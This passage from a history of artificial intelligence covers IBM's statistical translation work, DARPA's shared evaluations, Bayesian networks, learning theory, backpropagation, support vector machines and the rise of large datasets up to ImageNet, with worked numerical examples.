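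The language model could often put scrambled words back in order. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues scrambled 38 English sentences of up to ten words and had a trigram model find the most probable order for each. It recovered 24 exactly and put another eight in a different order with the same meaning. One of the six failures was "In our missions research organization has two."

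The translation model needs to know which French words go with which English ones, and Hansard does not contain that information. Brown and colleagues used the EM algorithm again, with the links between words in place of the hidden states. Their simplest version, Model 1, ignores word order. It starts by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. For each French word $f$ in a sentence, it then divides the credit among the English words $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ in the matching sentence, giving the word $e$ the share

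$$\frac{t(f \mid e)}{\sum_i t(f \mid e_i)}$$

where $t(f \mid e)$ is the current estimate of the chance that $e$ translates as $f$. Adding up the shares over all the sentences gives new estimates, and the process repeats.

Two pairs of phrases are enough to show the method: "the house" with "la maison", and "the flower" with "la fleur". This example leaves out the full model's empty English word, which accounts for French words with no English counterpart. Each English word starts with a probability of one third for each of the three French words. The first round splits the count for each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. For "the", this adds a half for "la" from each pair, making 1, and a half each for "maison" and "fleur". Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For "house", the counts are a half for "la" and a half for "maison".

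| Estimated chance | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" translates as "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "the" translates as "maison" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "house" translates as "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| "house" translates as "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

In the second round, the program assigns two-thirds of the credit for "maison" to "house", because "the" now spreads its probability over three French words. The probability of translating "house" as "maison" therefore rises, which leaves more of the credit for "la" to "the". Further rounds bring the values in the first and third rows closer to 1. The only information the program receives about either language is which phrases match.

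*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) set out the full mathematics in five models. An English and a French sentence of ten words each can be linked in $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, ways. Model 1, the simplest, avoids listing them all because the sum over them can be rearranged so that the work for each word pair grows only with the combined length of the sentences. Model 1 also has a single best solution, which the training algorithm reaches from any sensible starting point. The other four models add the positions of the words, the number of French words that each English word tends to produce, and the tendency of phrases to move together. Training for each of these starts from the values learned by a simpler model.

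### How well it translated

The group had matched about three million sentence pairs from Hansard by comparing sentence lengths, but the experiments in the 1990 paper trained the translation model on only a small part of them. In one experiment, with 40,000 pairs and 9,000 words in each language, the program learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also gave "hear" a 0.992 probability of becoming "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and "hear" apparently had few other uses in the sample. The method had found a pattern that was accurate for Hansard but wrong for English in general.

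A second experiment tested translation from French to English, using 117,000 sentence pairs and a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words. Brown and colleagues sorted the program's translations of 73 new sentences into five categories.

| Result | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the official translation | 4 | 5% |
| Same meaning in different words | 18 | 25% |
| A legitimate translation with a different meaning from the official one | 13 | 18% |
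| Sensible English, but not a translation | 11 | 15% |
| Ungrammatical | 27 | 37% |

The researchers counted the first three categories as successes, for a success rate of 48 per cent. One of them then corrected the bad translations, which took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type all the translations from scratch. The test was small, the researchers judged the translations themselves, and they had no other translation program to compare theirs with. More than half of the output was unusable, on a task that the paper called very simple. The result was interesting because no one in the group had written any rules of French, or could speak it when the project began.

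The 1993 paper describes models trained on 1,778,620 sentence pairs, with vocabularies of 42,005 English and 58,016 French words. These vocabularies allowed about 2.4 billion word pairs, each with its own translation probability, but only about 25 million pairs occurred together in the data, and about 1.7 million probabilities remained after 12 rounds of training. The program used less than 100 megabytes of memory, which the paper noted was by then available in a personal workstation. The paper showed how well the models matched English words with French words, but did not test whole translations.

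By then the system included a good deal of linguistics. Four members of the group took a two-week French course, and Mercer entered the forms of 12,000 French verbs. The group also added bilingual dictionaries, lists of names and some simple grammatical rearrangement. Brown said they had never objected to linguistics but "just didn't know any". Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reports that when Mercer was asked how he would deal with the system's 15 per cent error rate, he replied that he did not know whether machine translation would succeed.

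### The referee's report

The group had submitted its first results to COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. An anonymous referee replied that the statistical approach, which Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949, "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that the "crude force of computers is not science."

The conference accepted *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) and published it in its proceedings, although Jelinek said it had been rejected.

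In its 1990 paper, the group argued that the real obstacles in Weaver's day had been weak computers and a shortage of text that a computer could read. The first general-purpose electronic computer could store only twenty numbers. By 1990, according to the paper, computers were 100,000 times faster than in 1950. The early limits explain why Weaver's idea could not have worked in his own time, but they don't justify the referee's criticism of results obtained in 1988.

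### DARPA's shared tests

IBM's head of computer science regarded the translation project as a luxury, so the group sought outside money and got a three-year contract from DARPA, as ARPA was by then called. The official in charge was Charles Wayne, who had begun a new speech programme there in 1986. Since John Pierce's letter of 1969, speech researchers had faced the charge that their work was glamour and deceit, and that nobody learned anything from it. Wayne responded by adopting the working methods that Jelinek's group already used.

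IBM compared each new version of its recogniser with the last on the same recordings, using the same score. Wayne extended this practice to a DARPA programme. DARPA gave every group in the programme the same training material, tested them all on the same new material, and scored the results automatically by a rule fixed in advance. Liberman calls this the common task method.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a program transcribes "send the mail today" as "send the nail to day", it has two words wrong and one extra, so its error rate is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. Calculating the score doesn't require anyone to judge whether the program understood anything, and it prevents laboratories from choosing flattering examples.

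Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Wayne's method spread anyway, and Liberman gives several reasons. A newcomer could enter with a good idea and no data of their own. The groups could see which ideas worked because they were all solving the same problem. DARPA could also show its superiors a falling error rate year after year, which helped it keep paying for research that had not yet led to a successful product. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

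Sharing data helped IBM too. Dictionaries and collections of translated text were expensive, and Jelinek wanted others to share the cost. In 1987 he asked DARPA to support a national collection of language data. He thought a university should hold it, because the owners of texts would overcharge a rich company like IBM. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1989 IBM gave its matched sentences from Hansard to the field's professional association.

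The tests addressed Pierce's complaint about method better than his complaint about knowledge. A falling error rate shows that a program is getting better at the test, but Pierce could have objected that the program still did not understand speech. DARPA was betting that enough small improvements would produce something useful even without that understanding.

### How fast the field changed

DARPA's meetings also brought together people who would not otherwise have talked. Brown and Mercer remember discussing the EM algorithm while others talked about semantics and grammar, with neither side understanding the other. But some people changed their minds, including Bob Moore, who worked on formal grammars. In *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010), Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that the approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began meeting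 Jelinek regularly at DARPA's events, and he gradually came to accept the approach.

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), measured the change across about 12,500 computational linguistics papers. Their program grouped words that tend to occur in the same papers into topics and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. They gave the label "probabilistic models" to a topic whose typical words include "model", "probability" and "data". Its share began to rise in 1988, the year of IBM's first translation paper and an influential statistical tagger by Kenneth Church. The share of topics about meaning, such as story understanding and logical semantics, fell steeply between 1978 and 2001.

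Hall and colleagues then looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the statistical topics. Six were about speech or came from authors who had already published on it. Only one had appeared at the annual meeting of the field's main association, while five had appeared at COLING, the conference with the hostile referee. This supports the view that the methods came from speech engineering, although ten papers is a small sample.

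The counts have some weaknesses because Hall and colleagues chose and labelled the topics themselves and the collection changed over time. It includes the proceedings of DARPA's speech and language workshops from 1989 to 1994, which produced a large temporary spike in papers on speech recognition. Part of the apparent conversion therefore came from speech engineers arriving rather than existing researchers changing methods. But the trend continued after the workshops ended, and according to Communications of the ACM, statistical parsing displaced hand-written rules in about 1992.

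Translation adopted statistical methods more slowly. At the end of the 1990s statistical systems were still a minority, partly because few computational linguists had known the mathematics when the IBM papers came out. The group that wrote those papers had also broken up. In 1993 Jelinek went to Johns Hopkins University, and Brown and Mercer left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, which offered them 50 per cent more money. Leonard Baum had been the original partner of the fund's founder.

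Church attributes the revival of statistics around 1990 mainly to the sudden supply of text, and also to the AI winter, which made researchers and funders receptive to modest methods with reliable results. He and his allies deliberately chose easy problems, such as part-of-speech tagging, after the field had failed for years to make progress on hard ones. In 1993 they started a small workshop on very large corpora because they wanted "a seat at the table". By 2007 he was complaining that the statistical approach left hardly any room for others.

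## Probability and trained networks return to AI, 1985–2000

Computational linguists adopted statistics because speech engineers had shown that it worked. In the rest of AI, the return to statistics began with an argument about how programs should handle uncertain knowledge. Expert systems such as MYCIN attached certainty factors to their rules, and these gave plainly wrong answers in some very simple situations.

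### Where certainty factors go wrong

Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl nuclear accident had killed thousands of people. Suppose each report supports the claim with a certainty factor of 0.6. Under MYCIN's formula, each new report removes 60 per cent of the remaining doubt, so the total rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and then to 0.936. The formula cannot account for reports that share a source. If all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, the later two reports add almost nothing and the total should stay near 0.6.

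The underlying problem is that each rule has to work regardless of what else is known. This is fine for logical rules, such as "if two lines are parallel, they never meet." Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, used jelly beans to show that it can fail for uncertain rules. A person holds one of three opaque jars, chosen at random. The first contains one white bean and one black, the second two white, and the third two black. She draws beans one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. If her first bean is black, the chance that she holds the first jar stays at one third. If she has already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that she holds the first jar. The rule "if the bean is black, this is the first jar" would need a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a rule can have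 only one.

The same problem arises with Sherlock Holmes's burglar alarm if a small earthquake can also set it off. When Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, the rules raise his belief that an earthquake happened, then that the alarm went off, and then that there was a burglary. The report should instead lower his belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't help, since it would also apply on days when nobody had heard the alarm. One could write a separate rule for every combination of observations, but ten yes-or-no observations would need 1,024 rules.

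### Ten numbers instead of 31

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, had worked on heuristic search before he turned to uncertainty. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he complained of a widespread "myth" in AI that a program had to break some of the rules of probability to reason well about uncertain knowledge.

Researchers who avoided probability usually did so because a full table of probabilities for $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ entries. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), Pearl argued that human knowledge can't be stored in such a table. People hesitate to put a number on a complicated combination of events, but they can easily say whether one thing directly affects another. He therefore started from judgements about direct effects, and his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) made the approach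 widely known.

A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from each fact to those it directly influences, with no loops. Each node has a small table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. Pearl's best-known example is another burglar alarm, whose owner has two neighbours, John and Mary, who promise to phone if they hear it. These are the numbers in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter from a later edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook:

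| Fact | Directly influenced by | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Nothing | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | Nothing | 0.002 |
| Alarm rings | Burglary, earthquake | 0.95 if both, 0.94 if only a burglary, 0.29 if only an earthquake, 0.001 if neither |
| John calls | Alarm | 0.90 if it rings, 0.05 if not |
| Mary calls | Alarm | 0.70 if it rings, 0.01 if not |

The network needs 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers. A full table needs 31, because five facts have 32 combinations and their probabilities add up to 1. The saving grows quickly with the number of facts. With 30 facts, each directly influenced by five others, a network needs 960 numbers and a full table needs more than a billion.

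Suppose both neighbours call. If the alarm is ringing, the chance of this is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A burglary sets off the alarm about 94 per cent of the time, allowing for the small chance of an earthquake as well, so the chance of both calls given a burglary is 0.5922. Without a burglary the alarm rings only 0.16 per cent of the time, and the chance of both calls is 0.001493. Bayes' rule then gives

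$$P(\text{burglary} \mid \text{both call}) = \frac{0.5922 \times 0.001}{0.5922 \times 0.001 + 0.001493 \times 0.999} \approx 0.28$$

The calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.1 per cent to 28 per cent. If the owner then learns that there has been an earthquake, the same calculation lowers it to about 0.3 per cent. If the owner learns of the earthquake before knowing whether the alarm has rung or anyone has called, the probability stays at 0.1 per cent. Nobody had to write a rule for any of these cases. The Chernobyl reports are just as easy to handle, with an arrow from the telephone interview to each of the three reports.

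Pearl also had to prevent circular reasoning. Raising the probability of a burglary raises the probability of an alarm, and vice versa, so if two nodes kept updating each other, both probabilities could rise to certainty without any new evidence. In his 1982 method, each node stored the support from its causes separately from the support from its effects, and each new piece of evidence passed through a tree of nodes only once.

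Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, accepted the criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that Bayesian networks overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors. Heckerman built a network for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, and Microsoft used Bayesian networks in Windows to help people fix their printers.

### Cheeseman and the logicians

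Pearl's allies were a minority, as most AI researchers thought probabilistic methods needed too much computing and data. According to Simon Parsons in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, a group who felt that AI researchers were not considering probability fairly started the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985.

The most combative defence came the same year from Peter Cheeseman of SRI International. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the rival schemes were unnecessary and that the difficulties they were meant to solve "exist only in the minds of their inventors". He thought most of the confusion came from treating a probability as a frequency. If the probability that a patient has an infection is the share of past patients with exactly the same symptoms who had it, there will usually be no such patients to count. Cheeseman defined probability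 as a measure of belief given particular evidence, which a program can calculate from whatever evidence it has, making neutral assumptions about the rest.

Cheeseman addressed a puzzle that had led MYCIN's designers away from probability. An expert agreed that three findings gave a 0.7 probability that an organism was *Streptococcus*, but was uneasy about the implied 0.3 probability that it was not, because the findings were not evidence against it. Cheeseman replied that the designers had overlooked the probability before the tests. If that was 0.01, the findings had raised it to 0.7 and cut the probability of the opposite from 0.99 to 0.3. Both changes supported *Streptococcus*.

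Some critics said that a single probability can't distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Cheeseman imagined a black box that prints digits. The probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1 before anyone has seen any output, and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits with no pattern. But new evidence could move the estimate less after those 10,000 digits, and a second number, the standard deviation, can record this difference when it matters.

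He criticized the logicists just as strongly. He thought "All birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which is one piece of evidence to weigh with others. Calculating a probability requires combining every relevant line of reasoning, whereas a single line is enough for a logical proof.

The logicists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had objected in 1969 that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign numerical probabilities. Pearl's networks largely answered this, since an expert has to supply only a few numbers for each fact and can usually choose the easier direction, from disease to symptom. A harder objection to answer was that a Bayesian network covers a fixed list of facts, so a network for one house doesn't cover the house next door, whereas a single logical sentence can cover every house. Researchers spent much of the 1990s trying to combine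 the generality of logic with probability.

The worry about computing was also justified. Greg Cooper, who had earlier tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on its exact numbers, proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The reason is that any logical formula can be turned into a network. Each letter has a probability of 0.5 of being true, and the nodes for "and", "or" and "not" have values that follow from their inputs. The formula "(p or q) and not p" is true for one of the four combinations of p and q, so its node has a probability of 0.25. A program that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could also quickly determine whether any formula can be true, by checking whether its probability is above zero.

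This is close to the trade-off that Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman had found in logic, and it had similar practical consequences. In networks with at most one path between any two nodes, such as the burglary network, the computation grows only in proportion to the network's size. For other networks, researchers used random sampling to get approximate answers, although approximation is also intractable in the worst case. I think Cheeseman was right about how to reason under uncertainty but too dismissive of the amount of computation it takes.

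 Cheeseman also wanted programs to learn their probabilities from data, because he thought that asking experts for them filtered the same information badly.

### How many examples are enough

Bayesian networks made probability acceptable in AI, but people usually still drew the diagrams and often supplied the probabilities. Learning from examples needed its own theory, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant of Harvard University published "A Theory of the Learnable". Complexity theorists already studied which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and the paper extended this question to learning.

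In the form of Valiant's definition that became standard, the learner receives examples drawn at random, each with the right answer, and has to find a rule that predicts the answers to new examples from the same source. No procedure can guarantee a perfect rule, because the sample may be unrepresentative, so the definition allows a small error rate $\varepsilon$ and a small chance $\delta$ of failing altogether. A class of rules is learnable if some procedure can meet any choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, for every rule in the class and every source of examples. The number of examples and the computing time may grow only moderately as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink or the rules become longer.

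A short argument shows how many examples are enough when the class contains a limited number of rules, $|H|$, one of which is correct. A bad rule, with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, has a chance below $1-\varepsilon$ of getting a random example right, so its chance of getting $m$ examples right is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules. The chance that any of them survives all the examples is therefore below $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and this is no more than $\delta$ if

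$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose each case has ten yes-or-no features, and a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. There are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 such rules. The formula gives 140 examples for an error rate of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the features to 20 raises this to only 250, although the number of possible cases rises from 1,024 to over a million.

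The learner needs far more examples if it may consider every possible rule. Ten features allow $2^{1024}$ rules, and the formula gives a requirement of 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible cases, so the learner might as well memorise the answers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had said that significant learning needs prior structure, and Valiant's framework made it possible to calculate how much a given restriction on the rules helps.

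The formula covers the worst case, so learners often need far fewer examples, and it doesn't apply directly to models with continuously adjustable weights. For those, researchers used a measure of a model's flexibility that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had developed in Moscow around 1970. Few engineers chose a method because of these bounds, but the bounds gave computer scientists who valued proofs some theorems about learning.

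### Passing the error back

Neural networks returned to AI through a training method called backpropagation. The earlier perceptron rule could correct only the weights leading directly to the output. Backpropagation also corrects the weights of hidden units, which lie between input and output. Others had found the method earlier, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 thesis, but a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous.

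The method needs units that respond gradually. A perceptron unit is either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight usually changes nothing. Backpropagation replaces the switch with a smooth curve,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The output slides from 0 to 1, and its slope at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$.

In this example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit is learning "exclusive or". The first input is on and the second is off, so the output should be 1. The weights from the first input to the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are also 1 and −1. The example omits adjustable thresholds to keep the arithmetic short.

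1. Forward: the hidden units produce σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−1) = 0.269. The output unit receives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 and produces 0.614, which is 0.386 too low.
2. Error at the output: multiplying 0.386 by the slope, 0.614 × 0.386, gives an error signal of 0.092.
3. Error at the hidden units: each one's share is the output's signal times the weight connecting them times the hidden unit's own slope, which is 0.197 for both. The first gets 0.018 and the second −0.018.
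4. Correction: each weight changes by the signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carried. The weights into the output become 1.067 and −0.975, and those from the first input become 1.018 and −1.018.

With the new weights, the output rises from 0.614 to 0.628. The second hidden unit had been pulling the output down, so its signal was negative and the correction made it less active. Repeating this over many examples gradually reduces the error. The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, whereas testing a small change to each weight would take a forward pass per weight. Backpropagation is therefore thousands of times faster for a network with 10,000 weights.

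A network with a hidden layer of this kind can compute "exclusive or" using two hidden units. Both add up the inputs, but the first switches on when the sum is above 0.5 and the second when it is above 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and switches on when the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs | First hidden unit ("or") | Second hidden unit ("and") | Difference | Output |
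|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With large enough weights, the smooth units come as close to these values as one likes. Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. It follows the slope of the error downhill and can stop in a dip that is not the lowest point.

### Reading digits at Bell Labs

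According to Communications of the ACM, the first high-profile success of backpropagation was reading handwritten digits. The US Postal Service wanted to automate ZIP code reading and supplied Bell Labs with data. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues there trained a network on 7,291 digits from real envelopes and tested it on another 2,007.

Each unit in the network's first hidden layers took input from only a small patch of the image. Units covering different patches shared the same weights, so a detector for, say, a short vertical stroke worked anywhere in the image. This design, called a convolutional network, had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights to learn, which is the kind of restriction recommended in learning theory. The designers had built in knowledge about images but had not written any rules about the shapes of digits.

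Training took three days on a workstation. The network got 5 per cent of the test digits wrong, about twice the usual estimate for people on the same data. If errors are independent, a machine with that error rate reads only 77 per cent of five-digit ZIP codes correctly. But the network could reject digits it classified with low confidence and leave them for a person to read. Rejecting about 12 per cent of the digits cut the error rate on the rest to 1 per cent.

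NCR began using Bell Labs' technology in its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, and by 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day. By then the Bell Labs group had also reported an error rate below 1 per cent for a newer network trained on 60,000 digits. Few learning systems had done so much routine work. Reading digits suited neural networks because there were only ten possible answers and plenty of labelled examples.

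### Support vector machines

The strongest competitor to these networks came from the same laboratory, Bell Labs. Vapnik had moved there from Moscow, and in 1992 he, Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon introduced what became the support vector machine.

Like a perceptron, it compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Many different weights may separate the training examples, and the perceptron rule stops at the first it finds. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. With the answers $y_i$ written as 1 or −1, that means finding

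$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

In a support vector machine, only the training examples closest to the boundary between classes, called the support vectors, affect where the boundary goes. The training problem has a single minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse solution.

A straight boundary still can't handle "exclusive or". The remedy is to add features. If the machine also receives the product of the two inputs, the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Adding products by hand soon becomes hopeless, since a picture of 256 pixels has about 186 million products of up to four pixels. But the training procedure only ever needs to compare pairs of examples, and for these features the comparison is simply

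$$K(x, z) = (x \cdot z + 1)^4$$

The machine multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel, adds up the results, adds 1 and raises the total to the fourth power. This lets it use all 186 million features without calculating any of them. Functions such as $K$ are called kernels.

In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik reported an error rate of about 4.3 per cent on the postal digits, against 5.1 per cent for a Bell Labs convolutional network. Their method used no built-in knowledge of images. On a larger set of digits the two methods were about equal, and by 1998 the best convolutional network was slightly ahead.

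Accuracy alone doesn't explain why many researchers switched from neural networks to support vector machines, which were also easier to use. Two people who trained a support vector machine on the same data with the same settings got the same result, while a network's result also depended on its random starting weights, its number of layers and the skill of the person training it. The theory also explained how support vector machines could use millions of features without memorising the training examples, provided they left a wide gap between the classes. They worked well on a few thousand examples, which was all that most researchers had. However, the computation they needed grew at least with the square of the number of examples. With 60,000 examples, the table of comparisons has 3.6 billion entries, so the method was least convenient where data was plentiful.

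### Two separate movements

Russell and Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and it quickly became the standard undergraduate textbook. The book emphasized probabilistic methods and gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. It unified the field around the idea of an agent, which is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. An ideal agent chooses the action with the best expected result given what it knows, so probability was central to the book, as it had never been to the textbooks of the 1970s.

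Russell credits Pearl with much of the turn to probability and says that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that neural networks did not initially drive this change, and their own revival took place largely outside the AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and LeCun and many others had trained as engineers.

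Every number in Pearl's burglary network has a meaning that a person can check, such as how often Mary misses the alarm, whereas no single weight in LeCun's digit reader does. Pearl later dismissed the learning systems that came to dominate AI as "just fitting a curve to data".

As a student at the University of Manchester in 1994, Haigh saw the divisions within AI when he interviewed the members of the university's AI group. The professor called neural networks the most recent of AI's few "islands of success", while a colleague trained in philosophy insisted that AI should stand for "automated inference". Neural network researchers had held their own conference since 1987. As chair of the main European AI conference in 2011, Michael Wooldridge invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

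## Large datasets and graphics processors, 2001–2012

In 2001 two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before trying a new algorithm, they decided to see how much the existing ones would gain from more text. Researchers usually compared methods on a shared corpus of a million words or less and published whichever scored slightly higher. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill point out that papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora used about as much training text in 2000 as in 1995. By then the web held perhaps 500 billion words.

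### "Then" or "than"

The task was to fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Unusually, the training examples needed no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four learning programs on up to a billion words of news, science, literature and government transcripts. They tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. One program was a perceptron much like Rosenblatt's, and two others, winnow and naive Bayes, also weighed clues from the surrounding words.

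The fourth method did little more than look up examples in its training text. Given "bigger ___ a house", it found places with "bigger" before the gap and "a" after it, and chose the word that had filled the gap most often. If there were none, it matched only the word before, then only the word after, and finally chose whichever candidate was more common overall.

All four methods gained roughly the same amount of accuracy from each tenfold increase in text, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" from 96.2 to 98.8 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent.

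The common summary of this result, "simple methods with more data beat better methods", is true only if the simple method gets more text than its rivals. In the companion paper, which tested a slightly different set of programs, the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. When every program had the same text, the one that only memorised its training text was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The more important finding was that a ranking on a million words was a poor guide to the ranking on a billion, and much of the field's published work consisted of rankings at the smaller size.

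Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, a helpful word nearby had never appeared in the training text, so a larger corpus might have helped. In 42 per cent, more text would not have helped because the nearby words could not show which word was correct. One example was "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your king" is just as plausible until the reader gets to the end.

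Few other tasks come with the correct answers already in the text. Banko and Brill estimated that paying people to check the part-of-speech tags on a billion words would cost about $15 million. They also tried having the programs label new text, keeping only the cases on which ten versions of the same program agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2 per cent with 100 million words but fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million, lower than with the original million words alone.

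### The case for memorising

Google had far more text than Microsoft's researchers had used. In 2006 it counted the word sequences in about a trillion words of web pages, and Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced that the company would publish the counts for all 1,176,470,663 five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times. The web text was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, but it was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

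In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day to meet a real need, so huge numbers of examples of the input and output already exist. Part-of-speech tagging seems easier, but it had made less use of large data because people do it only when researchers pay them to. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* advised researchers to choose methods that could use the data that already existed.

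In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that memorising was a good policy for anyone with enough text. Translation programs of the time were mostly enormous tables of phrases, with general rules only for things like dates and numbers. They also wrote that in many tasks a method fails until the data passes some threshold. For example, James Hays and Alexei Efros had built a program that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

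The comparison with hand-written knowledge was the strongest part of the argument. A project called Halo had encoded part of a chemistry textbook in logic at a cost of $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding a trillion web pages would cost $10 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

Memorising still runs into the old problem of zero counts, because even a trillion words of text can't contain every sensible five-word sequence.

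"Simple" is also a misleading word for these methods. KDnuggets' *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015) points out that it can mean either few parameters or little elaborate design. A table of a billion phrase counts has about a billion parameters but very little design.

Halevy and colleagues recommended relying on words and word counts. They distrusted abstract representations that a program had learned for itself, which they thought were hard to learn or check and tended to lose information. This advice did not hold up well. Within three years, a program that learned its own representations had won the main competition in computer vision.

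### How ImageNet was built

That competition depended on a dataset of images labeled by hand. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted pictures of nearly everything that has a name. She took the list of names from WordNet, a dictionary that linguists and psychologists at Princeton had compiled by hand. WordNet groups synonyms and records how the groups are related, for example that a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. It has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and the project aimed for 500 to 1,000 pictures of each, or about 50 million in total.

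To collect pictures for ImageNet, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) entered each WordNet name into several image search engines. Because each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand results, they added broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidate images per category, but only about one search result in ten matched its category.

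The first plan for checking the ImageNet pictures was to pay undergraduates. In *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) reproduce the calculation that ended this plan. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the job would take one person about 19 years without sleep. They considered having a program do part of the sorting, but decided that a dataset made by machines could never be better than the best algorithm of the day. Instead, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

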